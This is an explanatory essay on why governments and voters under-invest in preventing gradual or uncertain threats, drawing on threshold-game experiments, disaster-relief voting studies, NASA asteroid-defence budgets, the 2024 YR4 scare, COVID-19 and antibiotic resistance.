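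$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tfrac{7}{8}\times 60 + \tfrac{1}{8}\times 1{,}000\right) \approx 89$$

The expected cost of waiting is less than the 100 the society would pay to act now, so waiting is slightly better. If being late means losing 10,000, the expected cost of waiting is about 651, and the society should pay the 100 now. The timetable is the same in both cases, and only the size of the irreversible loss differs.

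Waiting and acting early can both have irreversible consequences. Besley and Dixit (2018) include both risks in a model of climate catastrophe, in which a society that does nothing may suffer permanent damage and one that acts may spend money it can't recover on a problem that turns out to be minor. A society can reduce both risks by starting with the steps that take longest, or by paying to recognise the danger sooner, as NASA is doing with its asteroid telescope.

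In *Climate Change*, the economists Wagner and Weitzman argue against waiting by imagining an asteroid with a 5% chance of hitting Earth. If it were due in ten years, they think people would do everything possible to deflect it. If it were due in a hundred, they think people might spend a few more years arguing, but would not relax for 90 years on the grounds that a decade was enough to solve the problem. But if a decade really were enough, and astronomers kept watching, delaying the mission for a long time could be sensible.

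Their argument is stronger for the climate, because carbon dioxide stays in the air so long that a late start on cutting emissions cannot undo the earlier ones. They also point out that estimates of how much the planet warms when carbon dioxide doubles had not become more precise in over three decades. The UN's climate panel has since narrowed its likely range, from 1.5–4.5 °C to 2.5–4 °C in 2021, but waiting for that estimate would have meant about forty years of emissions after scientists first proposed the wider range.

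### Discounting

Economists usually give future losses less weight than present ones. With a discount rate $r$, a loss of $L$ that occurs in $t$ years counts today as

$$\frac{L}{(1+r)^t}$$

The table shows how much $1 million of future damage counts for at three rates.

| Years until the damage | 1% a year | 3% a year | 5% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $905,000 | $744,000 | $614,000 |
| 50 | $608,000 | $228,000 | $87,000 |
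| 100 | $370,000 | $52,000 | $7,600 |

At a discount rate of 3% a year, a society should pay no more than $52,000 today to prevent $1 million of damage in a century. One justification is that $52,000 invested at 3% would grow to $1 million by then. Another is that people will probably be richer in the future, and an extra dollar matters less to a rich person than to a poor one. Both justifications are weaker if the damage itself makes people poorer, or if it consists of deaths, which money cannot undo. Some economists also discount the future simply because it is later, but many philosophers think that a death in 2126 matters as much as a death today.

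Raising the discount rate from 1% to 5% makes damage a century from now count for almost 50 times less. Wagner and Weitzman think anyone who favours a high rate for climate change should have to justify it, because the worst outcomes would be so severe.

But discounting depends on when harm happens, not on how gradually it develops. A society that discounts the damage warming will do in 2126 should discount the damage from an asteroid impact that year by the same amount. Discounting also cannot explain why societies neglect harm that is already happening, such as deaths from antibiotic resistance.

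People can also easily confuse discounting future harm with leaving it for others to bear. *International Climate Agreements and the Scream of Greta* (Maggi and Staiger, 2022) models both the harm countries do to one another and the harm people living now do to later generations. Governments can bargain over harm that crosses borders, but people born in 2100 cannot offer anything today in return for lower emissions.

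### Who pays and who benefits

Deflecting an asteroid only requires paying for the mission, but reducing a harm that a society causes itself usually means giving up something useful, such as cheap fuel. The people who give it up get only a small share of the benefit.

Suppose each dollar that a country spends on cutting emissions prevents $3 of damage worldwide, and the country would have suffered 5% of that damage. The world as a whole gains from the spending, but the country gets back only 15 cents per dollar. It would do better to spend nothing and benefit from other countries' cuts, which economists call *free-riding*.

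In the early 1980s, the economist Jack Hirshleifer distinguished between two kinds of goods. As the Richmond Fed, a regional branch of the US central bank, explains, "summation" goods depend on everyone's combined effort, while one party acting alone can provide a "best-shot" good. Lower emissions are a summation good, while asteroid defence is a best-shot good because a single successful interception protects everyone. If a mission costs $1 billion and prevents $100 billion of expected damage, a country that would have suffered 5% of the damage saves itself $5 billion, so it should pay for the whole mission even if nobody else contributes.

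A country that could afford the mission might still hold back and hope that another would pay. In *Why Cooperate?*, a review of a book by the economist Scott Barrett, Anomaly (2009) notes that even best-shot goods tend to be undersupplied for this reason. But a few countries with space programmes should find it easier to agree than nearly 200 governments.

People have an incentive to free-ride when they cause a harm themselves and share its effects, whether it arrives slowly or quickly. Fishing fleets have this incentive even when they could wipe out a fish stock in a few seasons.

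### A game with ten players

A simple game shows when fear of a disaster is enough to prevent free-riding. Ten players can each give up to 20 units to a common fund, and nobody gets a contribution back, whatever the total. If the total falls short of 100, every player loses 30 units.

If everyone gives 10, no player can do better by changing. Someone who gives 9 saves 1 unit but loses 30, and someone who gives 11 wastes a unit. Game theorists call this a *Nash equilibrium*. Everyone giving zero is also an equilibrium, because a single player can add at most 20, which is not enough to prevent the loss. All ten prefer losing 10 to losing 30, so each will give if confident that the others will. This is a *coordination game*, and talking beforehand should help a lot.

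Now suppose the required total is equally likely to lie anywhere from 50 to 150. Once the fund holds 50, each extra unit raises the chance of avoiding the loss by one percentage point. To the player who gives it, that is worth

$$\frac{30}{150-50} = 0.30$$

but the unit costs 1. Below 50, an extra unit makes no difference at all. So each player does best by giving nothing, whatever the others do.

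If all ten players gave 15, the fund would reach 150 and they would certainly be safe. But a player who then dropped out would save 15 and face only a 15% chance of losing 30, an expected loss of 4.5. If everyone reasons this way, the fund stays empty and each player loses 30, when giving 15 each would have prevented it. This is a *prisoners' dilemma*, a situation in which each player gains by not cooperating, but all of them end up worse off than if they had all cooperated.

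None of these players misjudges the danger. Each extra unit is worth 0.30 to its giver but 3 to the group, so one person who owned all ten accounts would pay the full 150. A fully rational society would therefore take full precautions if it decided as one, but none if its ten rational members decided separately.

Cooperation is possible again if players know roughly where the threshold is. An extra unit returns 30 divided by the width of the range, so it is worth giving if the range is at most 30 units wide. If the threshold lies between 90 and 110, for example, a unit returns 1.50, and it is stable for everyone to give 11. Uncertainty about the size of the loss matters much less. If the threshold is exactly 100 and the loss is equally likely to be 10 or 50, the average loss is still 30, and players who go by the average will be willing to give 10.

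Barrett (2013) worked out a more general version of this theory in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*. It implies that a catastrophe with an unknown threshold gives countries much the same incentives as a purely gradual harm. In the ten-player game, once the fund holds 50, a player deciding whether to give another unit has the same incentives as if each missing unit reduced everyone's payoff by 0.30.

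### What players did with real money

Barrett describes a game with a known threshold that Manfred Milinski and colleagues tested in 2008. Students in groups of six each started with €40 and put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund in each of ten rounds. They kept their remaining money if the fund reached €120, and otherwise had a 90% chance of losing it. If everyone gave €20, each player would keep €20 for certain, but if nobody gave anything, each could expect to keep only €4. Even so, just five of the ten groups reached the target. Groups generally failed in other versions, where the chance of loss was 50% or 10%. At 10%, failing to reach the target was reasonable, since a player who gave nothing could expect to keep €36.

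Barrett thinks half of the groups failed at 90% mainly because players could not communicate. Later evidence supports this. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals, and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, by Hurlstone, White and Newell, describes a similar game that Alessandro Tavoni and colleagues ran with richer and poorer players. The players avoided catastrophe far more often when they could announce how much they planned to give.

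In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) let all players communicate and varied what the players knew. They divided 400 students at the University of Magdeburg into 40 groups of ten. Each student could contribute up to ten chips that cost €0.10 each and ten that cost €1 each, and every contributed chip earned each group member €0.05. If the group contributed too few, every member lost about €15. Before contributing, the students each proposed a group target and pledged an individual amount, neither of which was binding. The instructions did not mention the climate.

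| Chips needed | Loss per player | Average chips given | Groups that avoided the loss | Players who gave at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15 | 151 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 150 | €10–20 | 156 | 10 of 10 | 98% |
| 100–200 | €15 | 77 | 0 of 10 | 18% |
| 100–200 | €10–20 | 80 | 0 of 10 | 25% |

As the theory predicts, players cooperated when they knew the threshold, even if they did not know how large the loss would be. Two groups with a known threshold failed, and in each of them one player gave much less than promised. When the threshold was unknown, an expensive chip cost €1 and returned at most €0.20 to the player who gave it, so few players gave many of them. Contrary to the prediction that nobody would give anything, only about a third of the players gave nothing. Slightly more gave exactly ten chips, which cost them only €1 in total.

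In a follow-up, *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (2014), Barrett and Dannenberg looked for how wide the range of possible tipping points must be for cooperation to break down. In theory, the dividing line is the loss divided by the net cost of an expensive chip, or 15 / (1 − 0.05) = 15.8 chips.

| Chips needed | Width of the range | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Players who gave at least what they pledged |
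|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145–155 | 10 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140–160 | 20 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135–165 | 30 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100–200 | 100 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The results changed between widths of 10 and 20, as the theory predicted. The first and last rows match the 2012 results exactly, so the two papers appear to share those groups and are not fully independent tests.

Another of their papers, *Negotiating to Avoid “Gradual” versus “Dangerous” Climate Change* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014), comes closest to testing the claim about gradual threats. It added a version with no threshold, in which each missing chip did only a little harm. Groups gave 49 chips on average in this version, 77 when there was a threshold somewhere between 100 and 200, and 151 when it was known to be 150. So the possibility of a catastrophe increased giving by more than half, even when nobody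 knew where the threshold was.

However, the groups facing an unknown threshold also needed to give more. The best total for a group was 100 chips when the harm was gradual, with no threshold, and 200 when the threshold was unknown. Groups gave about half of the best total against the gradual harm and less than two-fifths of it against the uncertain catastrophe. Knowing the threshold mattered much more than whether the harm was gradual or abrupt.

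These one-round games may exaggerate how badly people cooperate. Hurlstone and colleagues had 240 people in Australia play ten rounds in groups of six. Groups had an average 90% chance of avoiding catastrophe when they knew the threshold was $120. When the threshold could be anywhere from $0 to $240, their average chance was 42%, compared with almost zero in the one-round games.

They also tested whether a warning would help. Some groups started with the wide range and learned halfway through that the threshold was between $84 and $156. Their chance of avoiding catastrophe was 38%, no better than without the warning. Groups that learned it was between $108 and $132 had a 61% chance, but with only ten groups in each version, the improvement was not statistically significant. Only two of those ten groups gave the $132 that guaranteed safety, which cost $22 per player instead of $20.

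Players who were warned halfway through the game still had five rounds to respond. Real warnings may come later, because the easiest way to locate a threshold is to get close to it. The waiting condition applies here too, since a society that learns exactly where the danger lies may no longer have time to prepare.

### Asteroids, warming and real treaties

An asteroid on a confirmed collision course resembles the game with a known threshold, but is even easier to deal with. Astronomers can predict when it will arrive and estimate how hard a spacecraft would have to push it. If they are unsure of its mass, one space agency can send a larger spacecraft, without depending on nine others as a player in the game does. So governments would have good reason to act against a confirmed impact even if people feared asteroids no more than warming. This also helps explain why the United States is willing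 to pay for a telescope that will protect everyone.

Warming is more like the game with an unknown threshold. Barrett and Dannenberg cite an estimate that the polar ice sheets could become unstable at a carbon dioxide concentration somewhere between 350 and 550 parts per million. The concentration is now above 420, already inside that range. Barrett told Climate Central that scientists will never be able to reduce the uncertainty to near zero. Governments have agreed to keep warming below 2 °C, but they still do not know where the danger begins.

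Barrett applies the same model to antibiotics. Resistant bacteria often reproduce less well than susceptible ones when no drug is present, so susceptible bacteria can outcompete them if people use the drug rarely enough. Below some level of use, resistance would stay rare, but nobody knows exactly what that level is.

Speed matters only indirectly in this account. Countries could find it easier to cooperate against a slow threat with a well-known threshold than against a fast one with an unknown threshold. Even knowing exactly when a disaster would happen would not be enough, because countries might still not know how much they had to do to prevent it.

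Real countries also differ in wealth and in how much they stand to lose, unlike most of the players in these games. The Japan Times' *Main challenge is how to price carbon* (2007) compares climate change to a family of asteroids, with a big, distant one that threatens everybody and several medium-sized ones that will probably hit poor countries near the equator much sooner. The countries that would benefit most from early action are therefore often not the ones with the most emissions to cut. Governments also answer to voters, who may care more about fuel prices than about a threshold decades away.

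But governments, unlike the players, can change the rules. The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, restricts trade with countries that stay out. In the ten-player game with a threshold between 50 and 150, a player who drops out when everyone else gives 15 gains 15 − 4.5 = 10.5. A trade penalty of 11 would remove that gain and make it stable for everyone to give 15. The economist William Nordhaus has proposed a similar arrangement for the climate, which *Earth stewardship* describes as a club whose members give each other trade benefits that outsiders do not get.

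Penalties were probably not the only reason the ozone treaty worked. Anomaly points out that the chemicals it restricted had fairly cheap substitutes, whereas replacing fossil fuels was much more expensive at the time. Pressure without penalties also seems to achieve little. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* describes a laboratory version of the 2015 Paris Agreement that named and shamed players who did too little. Players gave barely more than they would have without the shaming, and mostly less than they had promised.

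The games also keep the cost of giving fixed, while the cost of cutting emissions has fallen. If a unit in the ten-player game cost 0.25 instead of 1, a player who dropped out when everyone else gave 15 would save only 3.75 and face an expected loss of 4.5. Everyone giving 15 would then be stable, even with an unknown threshold and no penalty. Where a solar farm is cheaper than a gas plant, a country has a reason to build the solar farm even if it doesn't care about the climate.

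## Do sudden events make governments prepare?

Governments often act just after a dramatic event, even if the danger is no greater than before. If they judged dangers by expected loss, they would change their precautions whenever their estimate of a danger changed. Much of their work after a disaster goes to repairing the damage, and preparation for the next one often comes late or lapses.

### Focusing events and policy windows

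In a 1984 book, the political scientist John Kingdon asked how problems get the US government's attention. He described three largely independent streams: problems, solutions that specialists have already worked out, and politics, such as the public mood and which party holds power. A *policy window* opens when officials notice a problem while a solution is ready and the politics are favourable, and it usually closes soon.

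Officials may notice a problem through indicators, such as a rising death rate, or through a *focusing event*, a sudden, visible event that draws attention to it. Kingdon thought indicators often weren't enough to get officials' attention without such an event. If so, gradual threats are more likely to be overlooked, because they show up mainly in indicators.

Thomas Birkland later defined the term more strictly. A potential focusing event is sudden and fairly rare, and it causes harm or reveals that harm is possible. The harm falls mainly on one place or community, and officials and the public learn of the event at almost the same time. Birkland says "potential" because nobody can tell beforehand how much attention an event will get. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) applies his definition to COVID-19. In *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (2019), Birkland accepts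 that his theory explains events only in hindsight. This makes the theory hard to refute, since an event that changes nothing can count as one that failed to focus attention.

Reacting to an event is different from reacting to a probability. Suppose a river has flooded a town 5 times in 200 years, so the chance of a flood is about 2.5% a year. One more flood raises that estimate to 6 in 201 years, or about 3.0%, which justifies spending slightly more on flood walls. If the town had spent nothing for decades and now builds a large wall, the small rise in probability cannot explain the change. A single event can teach people much more when a hazard is new, as with the first accident in a new type of reactor.

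The Exxon Valdez oil spill in 1989 broke a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. But even a very prominent event may not change policy. School shootings, for example, often produce no new law because the two sides disagree about the solution. Birkland concludes that events can break deadlocks or speed up existing trends, but do not create policies by themselves.

### Votes for relief

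Elections are one reason why a government might wait for a disaster. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, tested whether US voters reward presidents for preparing for disasters or only for helping afterwards. They combined county results from the five presidential elections between 1988 and 2004 with records of disaster damage and federal spending. Relief included payments to farmers for lost crops, and preparedness included flood-control works and planning for earthquakes. Their model was

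$$V_{ct} = \beta_1 D_{ct} + \beta_2 R_{ct} + \beta_3 P_{ct} + \beta_4 V_{c,t-1} + \gamma_c + \eta_t + u_{ct}$$

Here $V_{ct}$ is the vote share of the president's party in county $c$ at election $t$. $D$, $R$ and $P$ are damage, relief and preparedness spending per person over the previous three years, on a logarithmic scale. $\gamma_c$ accounts for lasting differences between counties, $\eta_t$ accounts for national swings between elections, and $u_{ct}$ is the unexplained remainder. The estimates therefore show whether the president's party did unusually well in a county that had received unusually large sums.

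Raising relief spending from $1 to $10 per person gained the president's party about 0.77 percentage points of a county's vote, at a cost of about $27,000 per extra vote. The estimated effect of preparedness spending on the vote was slightly negative and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Yet Healy and Malhotra estimate that $1 of preparedness spending prevented about $7 of damage in a single election cycle and about $15 in total, after allowing for interest and for flood works wearing out. The standard error implies a range of roughly $3 to $27 for the total, so the spending paid for itself even at the low end. These figures are averages, so an additional dollar would prevent less damage if the government chose the best projects first.

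From 1985 to 2004 the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness. The gap widened over the period, measured by spending per person in the three years before each election.

| Election | Relief | Preparedness |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 | $5.00 | $1.41 |
| 1992 | $7.20 | $1.00 |
| 1996 | $37.42 | $1.11 |
| 2000 | $34.50 | $1.59 |
| 2004 | $68.18 | $0.53 |

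The last column leaves out grants to fire departments, which grew after 9/11 and mostly concerned terrorism. Including those grants, the 2004 figure is $3.55, still about a twentieth of relief spending.

Relief spending rose in counties that suffered more damage, but preparedness spending did not rise measurably. This is direct evidence that ordinary disasters did not make the federal government prepare, at least in the places they hit.

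Healy and Malhotra also looked into why voters behaved this way. Voters did not reward preparedness projects that began and ended within one president's term, so confusion about whom to credit is an unlikely explanation. Large projects won no more votes than small ones. Relief paid to individuals won votes, but relief for shared purposes, such as clearing debris, did not. Only 0.4% of preparedness money went to individuals, so the data cannot show whether voters would reward preparedness money paid to them directly. Voters may therefore have been responding as much to whether the benefit was private or public as to whether the government acted before or after a disaster.

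Very large disasters, however, can lead governments to prepare. In January 2005, experts called the weak levees in California's Central Valley a "ticking time bomb", but large-scale action came only after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans that August. In 2006, 64% of California's voters approved a $4.1 billion bond for flood control. Support was 67% in Los Angeles County, even though most of the work would not protect it.

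Such concern can fade quickly. In late 2006, 30% of New Orleans residents put repairing the levees, pumps and floodwalls among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% of the city's voters named hurricane protection and levees as their top concern. The change from two choices to one explains some of the drop, but probably not most of it. After an earlier hurricane, Betsy in 1965, the federal government had begun a project to improve the city's levees and planned to finish it by 1978. It later moved the date to 1991 and then to 2008, and the work was still incomplete when Katrina struck.

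### Do voters oppose prevention?

Healy and Malhotra concluded that voters seem interested only in relief after a disaster. Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, object that the election results don't show what voters want, because voters may not know what the government has done to prepare.

In a 2021 survey of 2,932 American adults, 69% wanted the government to prioritise prevention over relief, while 20% wanted the reverse. In an experiment, respondents rated hypothetical governors who had or had not increased spending on prevention and on relief. Respondents were told that a governor who spent more had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for it. Spending more on prevention raised a governor's support 3.3 times as much as spending more on relief. It also raised the share who would "definitely" vote for the governor by 9.9 percentage points,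 compared with 1.5 for relief.

Gilens and colleagues also looked at real votes, since people give up nothing by supporting a hypothetical governor. Between 1990 and 2022, state legislatures put 11 measures on disaster prevention to voters in general elections. Nine of them (82%) passed, compared with about 75% of all measures referred this way, but one more defeat would have erased the difference. Some of the votes also came soon after a disaster, as with the California bond. The results show that voters will sometimes pay for prevention, but not that they favour it over other spending.

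The two studies are compatible, because people in the survey knew exactly what each governor had done, whereas real voters rarely hear about a flood wall that held. A federal programme called Project Impact provides slight evidence that publicity matters. In the late 1990s it gave 57 communities grants to prepare for disasters and involved local businesses and leaders in the work. Healy and Malhotra found that the Democrats, who held the presidency, did 1.9% better between 1996 and 2000 in those counties than elsewhere, though other differences between the counties could explain this. The Bush administration cancelled the programme in February 2001, on the same day that an earthquake struck the Puget Sound area. People there later credited the programme with limiting the damage.

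Officials may also misjudge what voters want. Gilens and colleagues cite a study in which state legislators wrongly believed that their constituents cared more about relief than prevention. Nicholas Short, one of those colleagues, has since told officials that a backlash against spending on prevention is unlikely. But his conditions, quoted in Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026), are that the spending is not wasteful, that both parties back it and that officials explain why it is necessary.

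Those conditions matter because voters cannot easily check a politician's motives. In *Preventing Prevention*, Gailmard and Patty (2019) built a model in which politicians' motives are hidden from voters. Fully rational voters in the model are certain that the government spends too little on prevention, yet they usually re-elect it and would punish a government that spent more. One possible explanation is that extra spending could be a sign of corruption. However, respondents in the 2021 survey rated the risk of misspent money as a weaker reason to prefer relief than several others.

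Living through a disaster seems to do little to change people's minds about paying for preparedness. In *Ready When the Big One Comes?*, Bechtel and Mannino (2021) surveyed 2,618 Americans and found that those affected by disasters were no more willing than others to fund it, whether exposure was measured by their own reports or by disaster records for where they lived. Information about costs and benefits had a clearer effect. In one experiment, respondents considered a dam that would prevent $20 million of flood damage, at prices ranging from $2 million to $14 million, and supported it more when it was cheaper. So if disasters do lead to preparation, it is probably more through officials and news coverage than through victims' experience.

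### Asteroid laws without money

Asteroids are a good test of whether sudden events make governments prepare, because there have been several dramatic events and NASA's budget records go back decades. In 1989 the asteroid Asclepius passed close to Earth, and the next year Congress ordered a study of how to search for others. In July 1994 astronomers watched pieces of the comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 hit Jupiter, and Congress responded by asking for a survey of objects at least 1 km wide. In 1998, the year Hollywood released *Armageddon* and *Deep Impact*, NASA began a sustained search that aimed to find 90% of those objects within ten years.

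In 2004 astronomers discovered Apophis, an asteroid that will pass closer to Earth in 2029 than some satellites do. A year later Congress told NASA to find 90% of objects at least 140 m wide by 2020, but provided no money for the work. *How NASA's Planetary Defense Budget Grew By More Than 4000%* (Dreier, 2019) reports that NASA spent less than $4 million a year on the search for the next five years, less than its headquarters spent on travel. By January 2019 NASA had found only about 40% of these objects.

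The funding came in the 2010s. Spending rose about 42-fold, from $3.3 million in 2008 to $137.8 million in 2023. The table shows the main steps, in millions of dollars.

| Budget year | White House request | Actual spending |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| 2010 | 3.8 | 5.8 |
| 2011 | 20.8 | 7.8 |
| 2012 | 20.4 | 20.4 |
| 2013 | 20.5 | 20.5 |
| 2014 | 40.5 | 40.5 |
| 2015 | 40 | 40 |
| 2016 | 50 | 50 |
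| 2017 | 50 | 60 |
| 2018 | 50 | 76 |
| 2019 | 150 | 157 |

Casey Dreier works on space policy at the Planetary Society, which campaigns for space exploration. He argues that funding for asteroid searches followed NASA's plans for astronauts. In its budget request for 2011, NASA cancelled a programme to return people to the Moon, named asteroids among possible new destinations, and asked for five times as much money to search for them. It doubled the search budget in its request for 2014, which also proposed moving a small asteroid into orbit around the Moon for astronauts to explore. Both times, NASA gave the needs of human spaceflight as one reason for the increase.

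Others give more credit to the meteor that exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk in February 2013. *Planetary Decadal Embraces Planetary Defense, Endorses NEO Surveyor*, a 2022 article on the news site SpacePolicyOnline.com, says the explosion galvanised interest in the threat. But it also attributes the increase in search funding to the Obama administration's asteroid plans, so it only partly disagrees with Dreier.

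The timing supports Dreier. According to him, the White House had already settled on its 2014 request when the meteor exploded. The first request officials prepared entirely afterwards, for 2015, was $40 million, slightly less than the year before. Congress approved the 2014 money after the explosion, but it had also granted the full request for 2012, so the approval doesn't suggest unusual generosity.

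Chelyabinsk may have had slower effects. The request for 2016 was $10 million higher, and that year NASA set up an office to coordinate planetary defence. A national strategy for dealing with asteroids followed within two years. Neither the office nor the strategy had an obvious connection with astronauts, so Chelyabinsk, which made the danger vivid, is a reasonable explanation for them.

Dreier's explanation is also uncertain. The first large request came soon after the National Research Council's 2010 report, which showed what a bigger search could achieve. NASA officials also had good reason to mention the president's asteroid plans in a budget request, even if they wanted the money for other reasons.

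The largest increase came in 2019, when $98 million of the year's $157 million was for DART, the spacecraft that later hit an asteroid moon. The increase had little to do with astronauts or a recent impact. Congress had begun paying for DART in 2017, before NASA formally proposed it as a mission. Dreier thinks one reason was jobs at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory in Maryland, which managed the project. The laboratory was finishing a solar probe and had no other planetary mission of its own on the way.

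The NEO Surveyor telescope had a harder time because it had no such help at first. It repeatedly lost competitions for science funding to missions with more purely scientific aims, and some scientists did not consider the search for dangerous asteroids science. NASA took it on as a defence project in 2019. In March 2022 the White House proposed a two-year delay and cut the telescope's planned 2023 budget from $174.2 million to $39.9 million, although the project had no technical problems.

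### 2024 YR4 and the budgets that followed

The asteroid 2024 YR4 was nearly an ideal focusing event because it was sudden and rare, and the public could follow the danger almost as soon as officials could. Its probability of hitting Earth peaked at 3.1% on 18 February 2025, according to The Space Review's *An asteroid’s threatened impact may still impact planetary defense* (2025), and fell to almost nothing within days.

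The estimated chance of impact can be expected to rise and then collapse even when an asteroid is going to miss. For a newly discovered asteroid, astronomers can calculate only a band of places where it might be on a given date. The chance of an impact is roughly the share of the band that Earth covers. If the band is 100 Earth-widths long and includes Earth, the chance is about 1%. If better measurements shorten the band to 32 Earth-widths and Earth is still inside, the chance rises to 3.1%, although the asteroid has not changed course. Once the band no longer includes Earth, the chance drops to zero.

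The 4.3% chance of hitting the Moon disappeared in the same way. After the Webb telescope's observations, NASA calculated that the asteroid would pass 21,200 km from the Moon's surface. AAS Nova's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 Won’t Hit the Moon, New JWST Observations Show* (2026) gives 22,900 km, which matches NASA's figure if it is measured from the Moon's centre. The same research ruled out any impact with Earth in the next 100 years.

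The scare did produce some political interest. Near the scare's peak, Jared Isaacman, who later became head of NASA, wrote that planetary defence seemed "disproportionately underfunded". At a House hearing in May 2025, one congressman suggested that NASA should perhaps spend more on it. But a NASA official told the same hearing that the agency had looked for a way to send another mission to Apophis before its 2029 flyby and had found none it could afford.

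The $300 million that Congress gave the NEO Surveyor telescope for 2026 is weak evidence that the asteroid 2024 YR4 led to more spending. In 2022, long before anyone had seen the asteroid, NASA already planned to spend $200 million on the telescope in 2026. The telescope was also at its most expensive stage, with a launch possible as early as autumn 2027.

The White House wanted to cut NASA's total science funding for 2026 to $3.9 billion, but Congress provided $7.25 billion, as Kiraly reports. The Planetary Society's *NASA is funded. Now what?* gives the votes as 397 to 28 in the House and 82 to 15 in the Senate. President Trump signed the law on 23 January 2026. The amount Congress added to the White House's request for NEO Surveyor was therefore a small part of what it added for space science as a whole.

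In April 2026 the White House proposed similar cuts for 2027. *The FY 2027 NASA budget request* (Dreier, 2026) reports that the proposal would cut NASA's budget by 23% and its science budget by 46%, and would probably end 53 science missions. The proposal kept funding for NEO Surveyor, but also for a probe to Saturn's moon Titan and an astronomical telescope, neither of which protects anybody from asteroids. All three were close to launch, which is a simpler explanation for their survival than fear of an impact.

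Congress has not settled the 2027 budget. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* would give NASA $24.9 billion, about $6 billion more than the White House requested. Temporary funding runs out on 11 December 2026, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* (2026).

### Pandemics before and after COVID-19

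Unlike the asteroid, COVID-19 killed millions of people, but DeLeo and colleagues consider it a poor match for Birkland's definition of a focusing event. Experts had expected a pandemic of some kind, this one affected the whole world, and health officials knew about it before the public did. DeLeo and colleagues also call its onset slow, but only compared with disasters such as earthquakes. Chinese officials reported a cluster of infections on 31 December 2019, and the virus was spreading in American communities by late February.

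Congress had paid attention to new diseases before. DeLeo and colleagues counted mentions of these diseases each quarter from 1995 to 2020 in the Congressional Record, which reports what members say in Congress. They compared these counts with the number of cases worldwide.

| Disease | Additional cases | Increase in mentions |
|---|---|---|
| Bird flu | 8 | 32% |
| SARS | 685 | 16% |
| COVID-19 | 1.7 million | 70% |

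The percentages are approximate. On the logarithmic scale that such models normally use, the COVID-19 figure would be about a doubling.

Attention depended on more than the number of cases. Bird flu infected at most about 120 people a year, but experts feared it would start spreading easily between humans. Congress seems to have been reacting to a pandemic that might happen, which counts against the idea that politicians notice only disasters that have already happened. Bird flu and the 2014 Ebola epidemic also led to substantial changes in US policy.

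These efforts did not leave the United States well prepared in 2020. In Good Authority, where political scientists comment on the news, Neil Malhotra argued that this was largely because preparing does not win votes. His explanation is plausible, but his evidence came from floods, storms and other natural disasters, and voters may treat disease differently.

Between March and August 2020, Congress passed eleven laws in response to the pandemic, including $8.3 billion for the emergency health response and a $2 trillion economic package. DeLeo and colleagues found that all eleven dealt with the effects of the pandemic and none tried to prevent another. This resembles the preference for relief in the disaster budgets, but it is weak evidence that Congress learned nothing, because the study ended during the emergency. Governments later turned to prevention. Members of the World Health Organization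 adopted a pandemic agreement in May 2025, although the United States had pulled out of the talks that January.

American support for spending on disaster prevention seems to have outlasted the COVID-19 emergency, at least for the first few years, and has faded less than concern about the levees did in New Orleans. In the 2021 survey by Gilens and colleagues, even most Trump voters and most people with little trust in government said the government should have spent more on preparing before COVID-19, though that is an easy judgement to make in hindsight. But when the researchers surveyed another 2,104 people in 2023, support for spending more on disaster prevention had fallen by only 6.6 points on a 100-point scale. Support was almost the same for preventing public health disasters as for natural ones.

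### Investors and climate shocks

Nahidi (2026), in *Why a short, sharp climate shock affects your pension*, argues that investors react more strongly to sudden dangers than to slow ones, even though they do not need votes and lose money if they misjudge a risk. Floods, storms and lawsuits against oil companies can quickly change what investors expect, while rising seas and long droughts rarely cause the same immediate reaction. After the floods in Valencia in late 2024, for example, the financial effects were clear within days.

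Nahidi, a finance researcher at the University of Exeter, attributes this partly to attention, since a flood is vivid and easy to discuss in an investment meeting. Fund managers also have a reason to focus on the near future, because their employers often judge them on quarterly results. The article gives no figures for the size of the difference.

A strong reaction to a flood does not show that investors neglect slow damage, because prices may already reflect the slow damage they expect. Suppose everyone knows that rising seas will gradually reduce the value of a hotel by $10 million. Buyers will already offer less for it, so its price need not change when the sea rises by another few millimetres. An unexpected flood that causes $10 million of damage will lower the price at once.

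A better test would be whether prices are too high in places that face slow damage. If investors neglect rising seas, coastal property should later earn lower returns than similar property inland, as buyers gradually discover losses they could have foreseen. Even if investors do account for the risk, selling a threatened hotel only passes it to somebody else. Selling counts as precaution here only if lower prices lead owners to build sea walls or developers to build further inland.

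## Why has climate change drawn more action than antibiotic resistance?

The world spends far more per death on climate change than on antibiotic resistance. Both threats are gradual and caused by people, so the speed at which they arrive cannot explain the difference.

A lack of warning cannot explain why antibiotic resistance has drawn less action than climate change. Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin, warned in his 1945 Nobel lecture that taking too little of the drug could make microbes resistant. World Health Organization members adopted their first global action plan against resistance 70 years later, in 2015.

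### A creeping crisis

Some political scientists use the term *creeping crisis* for a threat that builds up over time and space, appears in scattered events and gets only partial attention from authorities. Baekkeskov, Rubin and colleagues (2020), in *Antimicrobial Resistance as a Global Health Crisis*, apply the term to antimicrobial resistance (AMR), the evolved ability of microbes to survive the drugs used against them. Antibiotic resistance is AMR in bacteria. The researchers argue that voters seldom reward politicians for preventing such a threat. The same is true of climate change, so something more specific to resistance must explain why it has drawn less action.

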